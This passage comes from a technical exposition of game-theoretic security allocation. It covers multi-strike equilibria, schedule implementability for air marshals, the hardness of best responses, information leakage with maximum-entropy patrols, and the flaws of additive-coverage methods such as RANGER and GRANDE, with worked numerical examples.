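Emadi and Bhattacharya turned this reasoning into a closed form. Number the targets from least to most valuable, and suppose the attacker equalizes the products over targets s to n. Let H be the sum of 1/w(t) over this group, and let g = n − m − s + 1, the number of targets in the group that remain open if the defender puts every guard there. Just below the group there may be r cheaper targets that the attacker also strikes. The possible values are:

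```
case 1   k · g / H
         if  H · w(s) ≥ k   (here r = 0)

case 2   w(s−r) + ... + w(s−1)  +  (k − r) · g / H
         if  H · w(s−r) > g   and   H · w(s) ≥ k − r > H · w(s−1)

case 3   δ · w(s−r)  +  w(s−r+1) + ... + w(s−1)  +  g · w(s),
         where  δ = k − r + 1 − H · w(s)
         if  H · w(s−r) ≤ g   and   H · w(s) ≥ k − r > H · w(s) − 1
```

The value of the game is the largest number that any s and r meeting the conditions can produce. The two-strike game falls under case 1 and the three-strike game under case 2, with s = 2 and r = 1.

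The condition H · w(s−r) > g compares two uses of a strike. A full strike on a low-value target earns that target's worth, while a full strike spread over the group earns g/H. In the three-strike game, A is worth 2 and g/H is 1.333, so the attacker should strike A with certainty.

Case 3 covers low-value targets that the attacker strikes only because he has strikes to spare. Suppose targets A, B, C and D are worth 1, 5, 6 and 7, and there are two guards and three strikes. Spreading one strike over B, C and D earns 1.96, compared with 1 from A, so the attacker uses his strikes on those three first. When B's attack probability reaches 1, C's and D's are 5/6 and 5/7, and probability times worth equals 5 for all three. Raising C's and D's probabilities further would gain nothing because the defender would guard those two. The attacker has used 2.548 strikes and puts the remaining 0.452 on A,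 for a payoff of 0.452 × 1 + 5 = 5.452.

If the guards can cover the whole group, the defender guards the m most valuable targets without randomizing. The attacker then gains only from the less valuable targets.

### Checking the formulas

A small linear program provides an independent check. The defender wants to minimize the sum of the attacker's k largest values of w(t) · (1 − c(t)). Let q stand for the k-th largest of these and d(t) for the amount by which target t exceeds q:

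```
minimize    k · q  +  sum over t of d(t)
subject to  d(t)  ≥  w(t) · (1 − c(t)) − q   and   d(t) ≥ 0    for every t
            sum over t of c(t)  ≤  m,   each c between 0 and 1
```

This has 2n + 1 unknowns, and its answers for the three games above are 3.2, 14/3 and 5.452. In the last game the defender leaves A uncovered and covers B, C and D with probabilities 0.310, 0.833 and 0.857. The attacker then gets 3.452 from B and 1 from each of the others.

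The program also reveals two published errors. One is in the 2019 paper's separate formula for games with k + m > n, which is off by one. For four targets worth 1 each, with three strikes and two guards, the formula gives 0.75. The correct value is 1.5, because two targets are always unguarded and the attacker strikes each target with probability 3/4.

*On the Characterization of Saddle Point Equilibrium for Security Games* (Emadi and Bhattacharya, 2020), a follow-up, corrects this. But it adds a second formula, derived from the defender's side, in which one condition is too strict by one. For the worths 1, 5, 6 and 7, this second formula gives 6 instead of 5.452. The formula from the attacker's side, with the three cases above, gives the right value in all these games.

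### From quadratic to linear time

The 2019 algorithm fills in a table with one cell for each combination of s and r, then takes the largest entry that meets its conditions. The table has (n − m)² cells when k + m ≤ n, or 8,100 for 100 targets and ten guards.

In 2020, Emadi and Bhattacharya showed that most of these cells cannot hold the answer. For case 2, at most one cell in each column meets the conditions, and if a cell fails, either the rest of its row or the rest of its column can be ruled out. A search can therefore move only right or down through the table, taking at most about 2n steps. For case 3, each s allows only one whole number r, which follows from H · w(s). The total time is proportional to n if the targets are already sorted by worth. Otherwise, sorting them takes time proportional to n log n.

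The saving hardly matters at 100 targets, because a computer fills in 8,100 cells almost instantly, but the saving grows in proportion to the number of targets.

### When the game is not zero-sum

When the attacker strikes once, ORIGAMI can ignore most of the defender's payoffs, because minimizing the attacker's best payoff is also best for the defender. This is no longer true when the attacker strikes several targets. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with two targets and one guard. Attacking target 1 earns the attacker 2 if it is guarded and 3 if not, while attacking target 2 earns 0 if it is guarded and 1 if not. The defender loses 1 if an attack on target 1 succeeds and 2 if an attack on target 2 succeeds. An attacker with one strike always hits target 1, so the defender should guard it. An attacker with two strikes hits both, so the defender should guard target 2 instead, where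 the guard prevents a larger loss.

*Security Games with Multiple Attacker Resources* (Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, 2011) gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for finding a Nash equilibrium of such games. The algorithm starts with no guards, so the attacker strikes the k targets with the highest payoffs for him. It then adds guards in fractions, keeping the strategies in equilibrium throughout.

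Korzhyk's dissertation works through a game with four targets, two strikes and three guards:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's payoff, unguarded | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Attacker's payoff, guarded | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| What a guard saves the defender if the attacker strikes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |

The attacker begins with targets 1 and 2. A guard saves more at target 2, so the algorithm adds coverage there until it reaches 1/3. At that point the attacker's payoff from target 2 has dropped to 3, the same as from target 3. With any more coverage on target 2 he would switch to target 3, so the algorithm holds coverage fixed and moves attack probability from target 2 to target 3. It stops when the probabilities are 3/5 and 2/5, because a guard then saves the same amount, 6/5, at either target. Coverage then rises by 1/3 at both, until the attacker's payoff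 from each falls to 2 and target 4 becomes equally attractive.

The algorithm continues in this way, alternating between the two players, and places the third guard after 11 steps:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage probability | 0.806 | 1 | 0.677 | 0.516 |
| Attack probability | 0.3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The attacker strikes target 2 every time, even though it always has a guard, because his payoff there is still 1 and his payoff at the other targets is only 0.968. Korzhyk proves that the algorithm needs at most 6n steps, each taking time proportional to n, so the total time is quadratic in n.

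These games can have several equilibria, but Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr show that the defender does not need to know which one the attacker is playing. If each player uses a strategy from some equilibrium, the two strategies together also form an equilibrium.

### Seven types of equilibrium

The 2011 algorithm finds an equilibrium without showing what equilibria look like in general. Clanin and Bhattacharya classify them by how often each target is struck and guarded: never, sometimes or always. Typically, several targets are in the middle on both counts. If all the payoffs differ, at most one target can be in each of three borderline groups, and the presence or absence of these targets gives six types:

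| | No borderline target of the kinds at right | One target sometimes struck, never guarded | One target sometimes struck, always guarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No target always struck, sometimes guarded** | I.A.i | I.A.ii | I.A.iii |
| **One target always struck, sometimes guarded** | I.B.i | I.B.ii | I.B.iii |

The seventh, type II, can occur only if there are more guards than strikes. When it occurs, every strike lands on a guarded target.

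The games whose targets are worth 2, 3, 4 and 6 are of type I.A.i, whether the attacker has two strikes or three. The game whose targets are worth 1, 5, 6 and 7 is of type I.B.ii, because the attacker sometimes strikes A, which never has a guard, and always strikes B, which sometimes has one. If a game has an equilibrium of type I.A.i, I.B.ii or I.B.iii, it has no other. Equilibria of the other three types in the table come in continuous ranges.

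To find an equilibrium, the algorithm tries every combination of three numbers: how many targets both players ignore, how many the attacker always strikes and the defender never guards, and how many the attacker always strikes and the defender always guards. For each combination and type, the payoffs determine which targets belong in each group, leaving one candidate to test. This takes time proportional to n³, which is slower than the quadratic method of 2011, but it gives an explicit description of the equilibrium. If guards stop attacks completely, only five types remain and the time falls to n², or to n if the game is also zero-sum.

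Some of the paper's printed payoff formulas have sign errors, so anyone programming these results should work from the attack and coverage probabilities, whose general expressions are correct. In the four-target game with two strikes, those probabilities lead to an attacker payoff of 3.2, but the general payoff formula in the appendix gives −3.2 and the formula for fully protective guards gives 9.6.

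### When the attacker is watching

Korzhyk and colleagues prove that, with one strike and guards who can go anywhere, any strategy that is optimal to commit to is also a Nash equilibrium strategy, even in a general-sum game. With two strikes this can fail badly, as in the following game with one guard:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender's payoff, guarded / unguarded | −10 / −11 | 0 / −3 | 0 / −3 |
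| Attacker's payoff, guarded / unguarded | 1 / 3 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 2 |

An attack on target 1 does the defender great harm, and a guard there reduces it only slightly. The guard is still useful as a deterrent if the attacker is watching. The defender's best commitment is to cover the three targets with probabilities 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, which makes them equally attractive to the attacker. If ties are broken in the defender's favor, the attacker strikes targets 2 and 3, and the defender gets −5.

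If the attacker cannot see the coverage, guarding target 1 does not deter the attacker. In the only Nash equilibrium, the guard splits its time between targets 2 and 3. The attacker always strikes target 1, along with one of the other two chosen at random, and the defender gets −12.5.

A defender who doesn't know whether the attacker is watching can compare the losses from the two possible mistakes. If the defender commits to 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 but the attacker plays the Nash strategy, the defender gets −12.83, which is 0.33 less than the Nash strategy would give. If the defender plays the Nash strategy but the attacker is watching, the defender gets −12.5 when −5 was available, a loss of 7.5.

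Korzhyk and colleagues measured how often such conflicts occur by generating 1,000 random games with ten targets for each of many settings. With one strike and no schedules, the commitment strategy was always a Nash strategy, as the theory predicts. With two or three strikes, in many games it was not, over a wide range of numbers of guards.

The commitment strategy is also much harder to compute. Korzhyk proves this by turning the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit, into a security game. Each item becomes a target, and covering it with a probability equal to the item's weight is just enough to send the attacker to a worthless dummy target, which saves the defender the item's value.

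Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 and the values are 3, 3 and 5. One guard can deter attacks on the first two targets, saving 6, or on the third, saving 5. The best set is easy to find with three targets, but no known method finds it in polynomial time for all games. The problem is only weakly NP-hard, meaning the proof relies on payoffs with many digits, so fast methods may exist when the numbers are small.

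### What the algorithms assume

All the fast methods in this section require interchangeable guards and interchangeable strikes, each of which affects a single target. They also require that a second guard at the same target add no protection. Korzhyk left open whether an equilibrium is still easy to find when guards differ in what they can protect or have to follow schedules.

The payoffs also have to be additive, because otherwise the attack and coverage probabilities don't determine the average payoff. Clanin and Bhattacharya suggest replacing a non-additive game with the nearest additive one, which introduces some error.

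## Coverage that no real schedule can deliver

Comb sampling and the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem turn coverage probabilities into real allocations when each guard protects one target. The conversion can fail when one guard protects several targets, as an air marshal does on a tour of several flights. Kiekintveld and colleagues give an example with three targets and one guard, who has only two possible schedules, {1, 2} and {2, 3}. The guard cannot cover targets 1 and 3 half the time each without also covering target 2, because both schedules include it. A coverage vector is implementable if some mixed strategy over real joint schedules produces it, so the vector (½, 0, ½) is not implementable here.

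ERASER-C, their extension of ERASER to schedules, rules this vector out by making the schedules the unknowns. Let q(s) be the probability that a marshal flies schedule s. The program keeps ERASER's constraints on the payoffs and computes coverage as follows:

```
c(t)  =  sum of q(s) over the schedules s that contain t,     c(t) ≤ 1
sum over s of q(s)  ≤  m,     0 ≤ q(s) ≤ 1
```

If there are several types of marshal, q(s) is a sum with one term per type, and each type has its own limit. In the three-target example, if targets 1 and 3 are each covered half the time, both schedules must have probability 1/2, so target 2 has coverage 1. Every mixed strategy in which no two marshals share a flight satisfies these constraints, but some solutions of the constraints do not correspond to any mixed strategy.

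### Five flights in a ring

Jain and colleagues demonstrate the failure with five flights and three marshals. Each marshal can fly one of the pairs {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4}, {4, 5} and {5, 1}, so the flights form a ring, and no flight may carry two marshals. The defender gets 1 if the attacker strikes a flight with a marshal on board and −5 if the flight has none. The attacker gets −1 and 5, respectively.

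ERASER-C can give each of the five pairs probability 1/2. This uses 2.5 of the three marshals, and since each flight belongs to two pairs, its coverage is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. In the program's solution, every flight therefore always has a marshal and the defender's payoff is 1.

Any two pairs that don't overlap cover four of the five flights, which leaves no pair for the third marshal to fly. The probabilities of the five pairs can therefore add up to at most 2, while ERASER-C's limit was 3. There are five joint schedules with two pairs, and each leaves a different flight uncovered. The defender does best by playing each one a fifth of the time, which gives every flight coverage of 0.8 and the defender a payoff of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−5) = −0.2.

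So ERASER-C gets the sign of the attacker's payoff wrong. Its answer suggests that attacking would give him −1, so he should stay at home if that option had a payoff of 0. In fact, he gains 0.2 on average by attacking.

Kiekintveld and colleagues had warned that the program needs more constraints if schedules can form rings with an odd number of flights. Their implementation assumed that each schedule had two flights and that no such rings occurred, and they found that on realistic data even simple heuristics could come close to the program's coverage. The air marshals' IRIS system used the program only for international trips with one outbound and one return flight. Domestic tours are longer and more complicated, so Jain and colleagues wrote a slower but correct algorithm, ASPEN, which works with joint schedules directly.

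ERASER-C's payoff is still a useful upper limit because its constraints never exclude a real strategy, though the limit can be loose, as in the ring example.

### Which kinds of schedule cause trouble

Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2010), in *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games*, worked out when an algorithm can find the defender's best commitment in polynomial time. The answer depends on the size of the schedules and on whether all resources can fly the same ones:

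| Resources | One target per schedule | Up to two targets, bipartite | Up to two targets, any pairs | Three or more targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| Differing | Polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

"Bipartite" means that the targets split into two groups and every pair takes one target from each. For example, a round trip pairs an outbound flight with a return flight. Every case listed as NP-hard is NP-hard even for zero-sum games.

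For identical marshals on round trips, ERASER-C's probabilities are always implementable. The proof again uses the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, applied to a table with a row for each outbound flight, a column for each return flight, and the probability of each round trip in its cell. No row or column adds up to more than 1, because no flight has coverage above 1. The theorem then splits the table into weighted plans, each a set of round trips that don't share a flight. Korzhyk uses a slightly stronger version of the theorem, which also guarantees that no plan needs more than m marshals.

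Take two outbound flights, two return flights and two marshals, and give each of the four possible round trips probability 1/2. The table splits evenly into two plans, and each covers all four flights:

```
0.5  0.5              1  0              0  1
0.5  0.5   =   0.5 ·  0  1   +   0.5 ·  1  0
```

Now suppose one marshal can fly only the two trips in the first plan and the other only the two trips in the second. ERASER-C still assigns each trip probability 1/2 and computes full coverage. But every trip in the first plan shares a flight with every trip in the second, so the two marshals can cover at most three of the four flights. The warning about odd rings does not apply here, because these flights form a ring of four. Marshals with different home cities cause no such problem if their flights do not overlap, because each city's table can then be split separately.

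If the pairs are not bipartite, the coverage probabilities may be impossible to achieve even when the marshals are identical. Korzhyk and colleagues allow a marshal to cover only part of a schedule, so three marshals can cover the ring of five flights by taking {1, 2}, {3, 4} and flight 5. But three marshals cannot cover two separate rings of three flights. Probability 1/2 on each of the six pairs again adds up to full coverage, but one of the rings always has at most one marshal, who can cover only two of its three flights.

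For schedules of three targets, they give an example with six targets and two guards. It works with the four schedules {1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5}, {2, 4, 6} and {3, 5, 6}. (The caption of their figure counts six schedules, but six at probability 1/2 would need three guards.) Each target is in two schedules, so using each schedule with probability 1/2 appears to cover every target with certainty. But any two of the schedules share a target, so two guards can cover at most five targets at once.

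The NP-hardness results need separate proofs, because an unimplementable answer from one program does not prove that the problem is hard. With identical resources and schedules of two targets, the problem is not hard. For schedules of three targets, Korzhyk and colleagues use the exact cover problem, which asks whether some of a given list of triples cover every item exactly once. The items become targets, the triples become schedules, and there is one guard for every three items. The defender gets 1 for a protected target and 0 for an unprotected one, so she can guarantee 1 only if an exact cover exists.

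The proof for differing resources turns a logical formula into a security game. Each variable becomes a ring of flights that two kinds of marshal can cover, one kind for "true" and one for "false". Covering the ring uses up all the marshals of one kind, leaving the other kind free to cover the clauses that their value satisfies. The marshals can cover every flight only if some assignment of values makes the formula true.

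### The shape of achievable coverage

Some of these cases are easy and others are not for a geometric reason. Each joint schedule can be written as a list with a 1 for each covered flight and a 0 for each open one, so (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) leaves the fifth flight open. A mixed strategy's coverage vector is a weighted average of these lists. The set of all such averages is a polytope, a solid with flat sides, and its corners are joint schedules.

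In the five-flight example, the inequality c(1) + c(2) + c(3) + c(4) + c(5) ≤ 4 defines one of the polytope's flat sides. ERASER-C's constraints omit this inequality, so they describe a larger solid that includes full coverage of all five flights. Adding the inequality would fix this example, but in general a polytope can have exponentially many sides, and there may be no known usable description of them.

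Separation and optimization are two useful operations on a polytope that don't require listing its sides. Separation takes a point and either confirms that it lies inside the polytope or finds a side that it violates. Optimization takes a weight for each target and finds the corner with the largest total weight. Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver proved that a polynomial-time method for one gives a polynomial-time method for the other.

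Optimizing over the polytope is the same problem as finding the defender's best response. If the attacker strikes target t with probability a(t), a guard there saves the defender a(t) · (Dp(t) − Du(t)) on average, so her best pure strategy is the joint schedule with the largest total savings. When guards can go anywhere, she covers the m targets with the largest savings. When guards are identical and each covers a pair of targets, she solves a matching problem, for which fast algorithms exist. Korzhyk and colleagues used this to obtain the polynomial entry in the table for pairs of any kind.

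### Solving the game is as hard as one best response

Xu (2016), in *The Mysteries of Security Games*, proved that for every set of defender pure strategies, a polynomial-time algorithm exists for the defender's best response if and only if one exists for solving all the zero-sum games with those strategies. The same equivalence holds for computing the strong Stackelberg equilibrium in general-sum games, and for computing the Nash equilibrium that is best or worst for the defender.

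To get from best responses to the equilibrium, consider the attacker's linear program in a zero-sum game:

```
minimize    r  +  sum over t of a(t) · Du(t)
subject to  r  ≥  sum over t in S of a(t) · (Dp(t) − Du(t))     for every joint schedule S
            sum over t of a(t)  =  1,     a(t) ≥ 0
```

This linear program has only n + 1 unknowns but one constraint for every joint schedule. All the constraints hold if the one with the largest right-hand side does, and the defender's best response to the attack probabilities identifies that constraint. The ellipsoid method, an algorithm for linear programs, needs only this check to run in polynomial time, and the corresponding solution for the defender mixes at most n + 1 joint schedules. In the five-flight ring, the attacker strikes each flight with probability 1/5, so each flight with a marshal adds 1.2 to the defender's expected payoff. Four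 such flights add 4.8, and the value is 4.8 − 5 = −0.2, as before.

The opposite direction is more surprising, because an equilibrium seems to contain much less information than the answers to all best-response questions. Xu's proof uses the equilibrium to test whether a coverage vector is achievable. For a vector c with no zeros, it builds a zero-sum game in which the defender gets 1/c(t) if the attacked target t is protected and 0 if it isn't. Coverage c would give her an expected payoff of 1 at every target, so the value of the game is at least 1 only if she can cover every target at least as often as c requires.

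Suppose someone proposes coverage of 0.9 on all five flights in the ring. A protected flight is then worth 1/0.9 to the defender. She can cover each flight only 0.8 of the time, so the game's value is 0.8/0.9 = 0.89, which is below 1, and the proposal fails. If the proposed coverage is 0.8, the value is exactly 1 and the proposal passes. By the theorem of Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver, a fast test of this kind is enough to optimize over the polytope.

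An algorithm designer therefore cannot avoid a hard best-response problem by solving the game directly, unless the payoffs are special. In an example from Xu, guards stand at the nodes of a network in which every node connects to every other, and each guard protects all the links at their node. If all links have the same payoffs, choosing the nodes at random is optimal. But finding the best response to an arbitrary attack strategy is NP-hard, and so is solving the game when the links can have any payoffs.

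The theorem lets researchers classify a new security problem by looking only at the best response. A patrol boat can travel only so far in an hour, so its schedule is a path through a grid of places and times. Finding the best paths for several boats is a network flow problem, so the game is easy to solve. Assigning airport passengers to teams of screening machines with limited capacity is a packing problem, so that game is NP-hard.

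Whether coverage probabilities are implementable can also depend on the structure of a road network. Letchford and Conitzer (2013), in *Solving Security Games on Graphs via Marginal Probabilities*, studied defenders who watch the nodes of a graph, and found that the type of graph and the type of schedule both matter. They solved some cases in polynomial time and proved others NP-hard. Xu points out that a greedy algorithm finds the best response in one of the polynomial cases, and a dynamic program finds it in another.

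A tree illustrates the greedy kind. Suppose two patrols start from the same base and each walks to the end of a road. One road passes A, which would save 4, and then forks to B, worth 3, and C, worth 2. Another road leads to D, worth 5. The greedy algorithm first picks the walk past A to B, for 7. With A and B already covered, the walk to C adds only 2, so the second patrol goes to D and the total is 12. For targets in a row, where each patrol covers several consecutive targets, a dynamic program moves along the row and stores the best total for each number of patrols used so far.

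The ellipsoid method runs in polynomial time but is slow in practice. Programs such as ASPEN use the same best-response step but add joint schedules one at a time to an ordinary linear program. Xu's theorem assumes a single attack and payoffs that depend only on whether the attacked target is protected, so it does not apply to games such as the Mumbai checkpoints, where the attacker chooses a route.

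### When the attacker sees part of the deployment

Even an implementable coverage vector gives the attacker's expected payoff only if he sees nothing on the day of the attack. In the five-flight ring, suppose he can find out whether flight 1 has a marshal. A fifth of the time it has none, and he attacks it for a payoff of 5. The rest of the time, one of the other four flights is open, so attacking any of them gives him 0.25 × 5 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.5 on average. His overall average is 1.4, seven times the 0.2 he gets without looking. The defender cannot reduce this while keeping coverage at 0.8 on every flight, because only one mixed strategy gives that coverage.

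Some information leakage is unavoidable whenever a fixed number of guards is always on duty. Suppose two guards protect four targets. If the attacker sees a guard at one target, he knows the other three share one guard. If he sees that the target is empty, he knows they share two. Xu, Dughmi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization* that observing any target whose protection varies lowers the total uncertainty about the others. The size of the drop depends on the mixed strategy, and it tends to be large for algorithms that mix few allocations.

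The four-target game with two guards and one strike shows how much there is to gain. The table sets three more strategies beside the two compared earlier, comb sampling and the strategy from the linear program. It gives the attacker's expected payoff, depending on whether he can check A before striking:

| Defender's strategy | Attacker sees nothing | Attacker sees whether A has a guard |
|---|---|---|
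| Comb sampling | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| The four-pair strategy from the linear program | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Maximum entropy with the same coverage | 1.6 | 2.22 |
| Best possible with the same coverage | 1.6 | 2.13 |
| A never guarded, the rest covered optimally | 2 | 2 |

If the defender knows that A leaks, she should leave it unguarded, since an attacker who learns that A is guarded can infer that only one guard is left for the three more valuable targets. If she is wrong about the leak, she loses 0.4 by doing this. The maximum-entropy strategy loses nothing when there is no leak, and when there is one, it recovers most of what a better choice of allocations could recover.

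The best strategy against a known leak is NP-hard to compute because the benefit of guarding one target now depends on which others are guarded. Xu and colleagues showed that the densest subgraph problem, which asks for the k nodes of a network with the most links among them, can be rewritten as the problem of finding the defender's best response. When only a few targets can leak, an algorithm can try every combination of guarding or not guarding them, and each time assign the remaining guards to the targets where they bring the largest benefit. The number of combinations doubles with each extra target that can leak.

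### Finding the most random strategy

A defender who uses the maximum-entropy strategy does not need to know which target leaks information. This strategy usually gives positive probability to every possible allocation, so in large games the defender has to sample allocations without listing them all.

This is possible because the strategy gives each target a weight, and the probability of an allocation is proportional to the product of the weights of the targets it protects. In the four-target game the weights are about 0.073, 0.196, 0.282 and 0.449. The product for C and D is 0.127, and the products for all six pairs add up to 0.337, so the probability of protecting C and D is 0.127/0.337 = 0.375.

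The method depends on computing that total of products without listing the allocations. Xu and colleagues show that the maximum-entropy strategy can be sampled in polynomial time if and only if the total can be computed in polynomial time. For patrols that move through space and time, computing the total is #P-hard (at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP), even with only two time steps.

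They found efficient methods for two practical cases. With a small, fixed number of patrollers, a dynamic program adds up the products one time step at a time, keeping a separate total for each combination of current positions. The other case is air marshals on international round trips. Marshals can often cover the same set of flights by pairing outbound and return flights in different ways, so the same set could be counted more than once. To prevent this, the algorithm sorts outbound flights by arrival time and return flights by departure time. Each set of flights then has exactly one pairing in which no two trips cross, and the algorithm counts only that pairing.

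For other games they propose a heuristic named CARD (Carathéodory Randomized Decomposition), which uses the polytope directly:

1. Pick a random direction and find the corner of the polytope that lies farthest in that direction. This corner is an allocation.
2. Draw a line from the corner through the desired coverage vector and continue until it hits a side of the polytope.
3. The coverage vector is a weighted average of the corner and the point where the line ended. Record the corner with its weight, and repeat the procedure within that side until only a corner is left.

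One run produces at most n + 1 allocations, but every run produces different ones. An agency that reruns CARD each day therefore draws from a very large set of allocations while keeping exactly the same coverage. The method does not guarantee maximum entropy, and it needs a manageably short list of the polytope's sides.

Xu and colleagues compared the entropy methods with the exact algorithm from the 2015 work on zero-sum games without schedules. The exact algorithm could handle only 25 to 30 targets, while the entropy methods solved games with 300 targets in under two minutes. The researchers also compared the quality of the strategies, averaging over 20 random games with 20 targets and six guards. When the defender knew which target leaked, the exact algorithm did best, with the entropy methods close behind. When her belief about the leak was inaccurate, or when the attacker had tricked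 her into expecting a leak that did not exist, both entropy methods did better than the exact algorithm.

The attacker's trick works because the exact algorithm moves guards in response to the supposed leak, which can draw them away from the target he wants. Modeling everything an attacker might observe over time is also impractical. Xu and colleagues estimate that the full game with nine locations, nine time steps and two patrollers would have on the order of 9¹⁸ × 2⁹, or about 8 × 10¹⁹, distinct states of knowledge. Their algorithm draws a maximum-entropy patrol for a game of that size in a few seconds.

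## Payoffs that are not sums over targets

Coverage probabilities have been enough so far because each payoff depended on one target or was a sum of terms that each did. They are insufficient when a payoff depends on two places jointly. If a route passes several possible checkpoints, one checkpoint stops the attacker as surely as two, so the second adds nothing. Some targets also back each other up, such as two bridges over the same river, so losing both does far more than twice the damage of losing one.

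### Checkpoints along one route

The probability that an attacker meets at least one checkpoint on a route made of two roads is

```
P(checkpoint on road 1)  +  P(checkpoint on road 2)  −  P(checkpoints on both)
```

The first two terms are coverage probabilities, but the third depends on which checkpoints the defender runs on the same day. If police cover each road on half the days, they catch every attacker who uses both roads by alternating between them, but only half of those attackers by covering both roads on the same days.

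RANGER, Tsai and colleagues' method for Mumbai's roads, leaves out the third term. Its linear program has one coverage probability per road and adds these up along the attacker's route. Jain and colleagues constructed a small example in which adding them this way goes wrong. Three parallel roads lead from the entry point to target 1, which is worth 1, and a single road leads from there to target 2, which is worth 2. The police have two checkpoints.

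Let a be the coverage of each parallel road and b the coverage of the onward road. RANGER makes the two targets equally attractive and uses up both checkpoints:

```
1 · (1 − a)  =  2 · (1 − a − b)
3a + b  =  2
```

The solution is a = 3/5 and b = 1/5, which would hold the attacker to 2/5 at either target if the police stopped him on the way to target 2 with probability 4/5, whichever parallel road he takes. They cannot do this, because whenever one checkpoint is on the onward road, the other is on a parallel road, and an attacker on that road meets both.

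The defender's actual payoff depends on how the police spread this overlap. If they spread it evenly over the three parallel roads, the attacker reaches target 2 with probability 4/15, for an expected payoff of 8/15. Comb sampling puts the whole overlap on one road, whatever their order. An attacker who takes that road reaches the target with probability 2/5, for an expected payoff of 4/5. The defender's payoff is therefore between −4/5 and −8/15. The worst case is −4/5, though Jain and colleagues give it as the best she can get from these probabilities.

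The optimal strategy plays each of the three pairs of parallel roads with probability 2/9, and each of the three pairs that include the onward road with probability 1/9. The police then stop the attacker with probability 5/9 on the way to target 1 and 7/9 on the way to target 2, so his expected payoff is 4/9 for either target.

The error grows with the worth of target 2. The table gives the attacker's payoff when target 2 is worth H:

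| Worth of target 2 | RANGER's estimate | Real payoff, overlap spread evenly | Real payoff, comb sampling | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 1.90 | 4.76 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 16.9 | 49.8 | 0.66 |
| H | H/(2H + 1) | H(H + 2)/(6H + 3) | H²/(2H + 1) | 2H/(3H + 3) |

Under the optimal police strategy, the attacker never gets more than 2/3, because the police can always keep one checkpoint on the onward road and put the other on a random parallel road. RANGER's probabilities give the attacker more than H/6, even with the overlap spread evenly. This is more than H/4 times the optimum, so the ratio grows without limit as H increases.

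RANGER also did badly on realistic maps. Jain and colleagues compared it with RUGGED, their exact algorithm, on games with two checkpoints and three targets worth 500 on average, running 30 trials for each kind of network. On maps of Mumbai with 45 and 129 intersections, RANGER's strategy was worse than optimal in 90 and 100 percent of trials, respectively. Compared with the optimal strategy, it lowered the defender's payoff by 215 and 250 on average, and by 721 in the worst trial. The researchers used comb sampling to turn RANGER's probabilities into allocations, so a better conversion might have reduced these losses.

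*Layered Graph Security Games* (2024) distinguishes binary payoffs, where a single interception ends the attack, from linear payoffs, where the attacker is penalized each time a patrol intercepts him. Adding the probabilities is exact for linear payoffs, and this is the game RANGER solves. In the example, an attacker who meets two checkpoints on the way to target 2 gets −H in the linear game and 0 in the binary game. Linear payoffs might suit a smuggler who pays a fine at each stop and drives on, but binary payoffs are usually the better model of security.

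Adding coverage probabilities can also be right for binary payoffs if the number of checkpoints may change from day to day. In the example, the police could block all three parallel roads on 3/5 of days, only the onward road on 1/5, and nothing on the rest. This uses two checkpoints a day on average, never puts two on the same route, and holds the attacker to the 2/5 that RANGER predicted. *Probability Distributions on Partially Ordered Sets and Network Interdiction Games* (Dahan, Amin and Jaillet, 2018) proves a general result for networks without loops. If the coverage probabilities add up to at most 1 along every route, some mixed strategy catches the attacker with exactly that total probability on each. The defender in the paper pays for each checkpoint instead of having a fixed number, and the equilibrium can be found in polynomial time. A police force with only two teams cannot use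 the strategy in the example, because blocking all three parallel roads takes three.

### Inspections that happen independently

In computer networks, the overlap is easier to calculate. *Game-theoretic Resource Allocation for Malicious Packet Detection in Computer Networks* (Vaněk, Yin and colleagues, 2012) studies a defender who inspects a fraction x(i) of the traffic at each node i, with a limit on the total traffic inspected. The nodes choose packets independently, so the probability that a malicious packet escapes detection is the product of 1 − x(i) over the nodes on its route. The inspection rates therefore determine the payoffs, but the products make the optimization problem nonlinear.

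The attacker can send packets from several computers at once, and he is penalized for each one that the defender detects. Finding the exact solution requires solving one nonlinear program for each of his plans. With five computers that can each attack one of five targets or none, he has 6⁵ = 7,776 plans.

The researchers' faster method, GRANDE (GReedy Algorithm for Network DEfense), sets the penalty to zero, which makes the game zero-sum, and raises inspection rates in small fixed steps. At each step it finds the attacker's best response to the current rates, then raises the rate at the node where the increase reduces the defender's loss the most per unit of traffic inspected.

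Vaněk and colleagues claim that GRANDE achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible improvement, but this guarantee does not hold in general. Greedy methods achieve it when the reduction in the defender's loss is submodular, meaning that each extra inspection helps less when there are already more of them. The reduction would be submodular if the attack stayed the same and sent at most one packet to each target. But the attacker may send two packets to the same target by separate routes, and the defender then has to catch both, so inspecting one route achieves nothing until she also inspects the other. The attacker also changes his plan as the inspection rates change, which is enough by itself to break the guarantee.

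Suppose there is one source and ten targets, each worth 1. All routes pass through a shared node with 1.1 units of traffic, and then each route passes through a node of its own with 1 unit. The defender can inspect 1.1 units in total, which is enough to stop all attacks at the shared node. GRANDE, however, always inspects at the node of the target currently under attack, because stopping that attack there takes slightly less inspection. The attacker then switches to another target, and GRANDE inspects at that target's node next. It ends up inspecting 11 percent of the traffic at each of the ten nodes, which reduces the attacker's payoff from 1 to 0.89, when it could have been 0.

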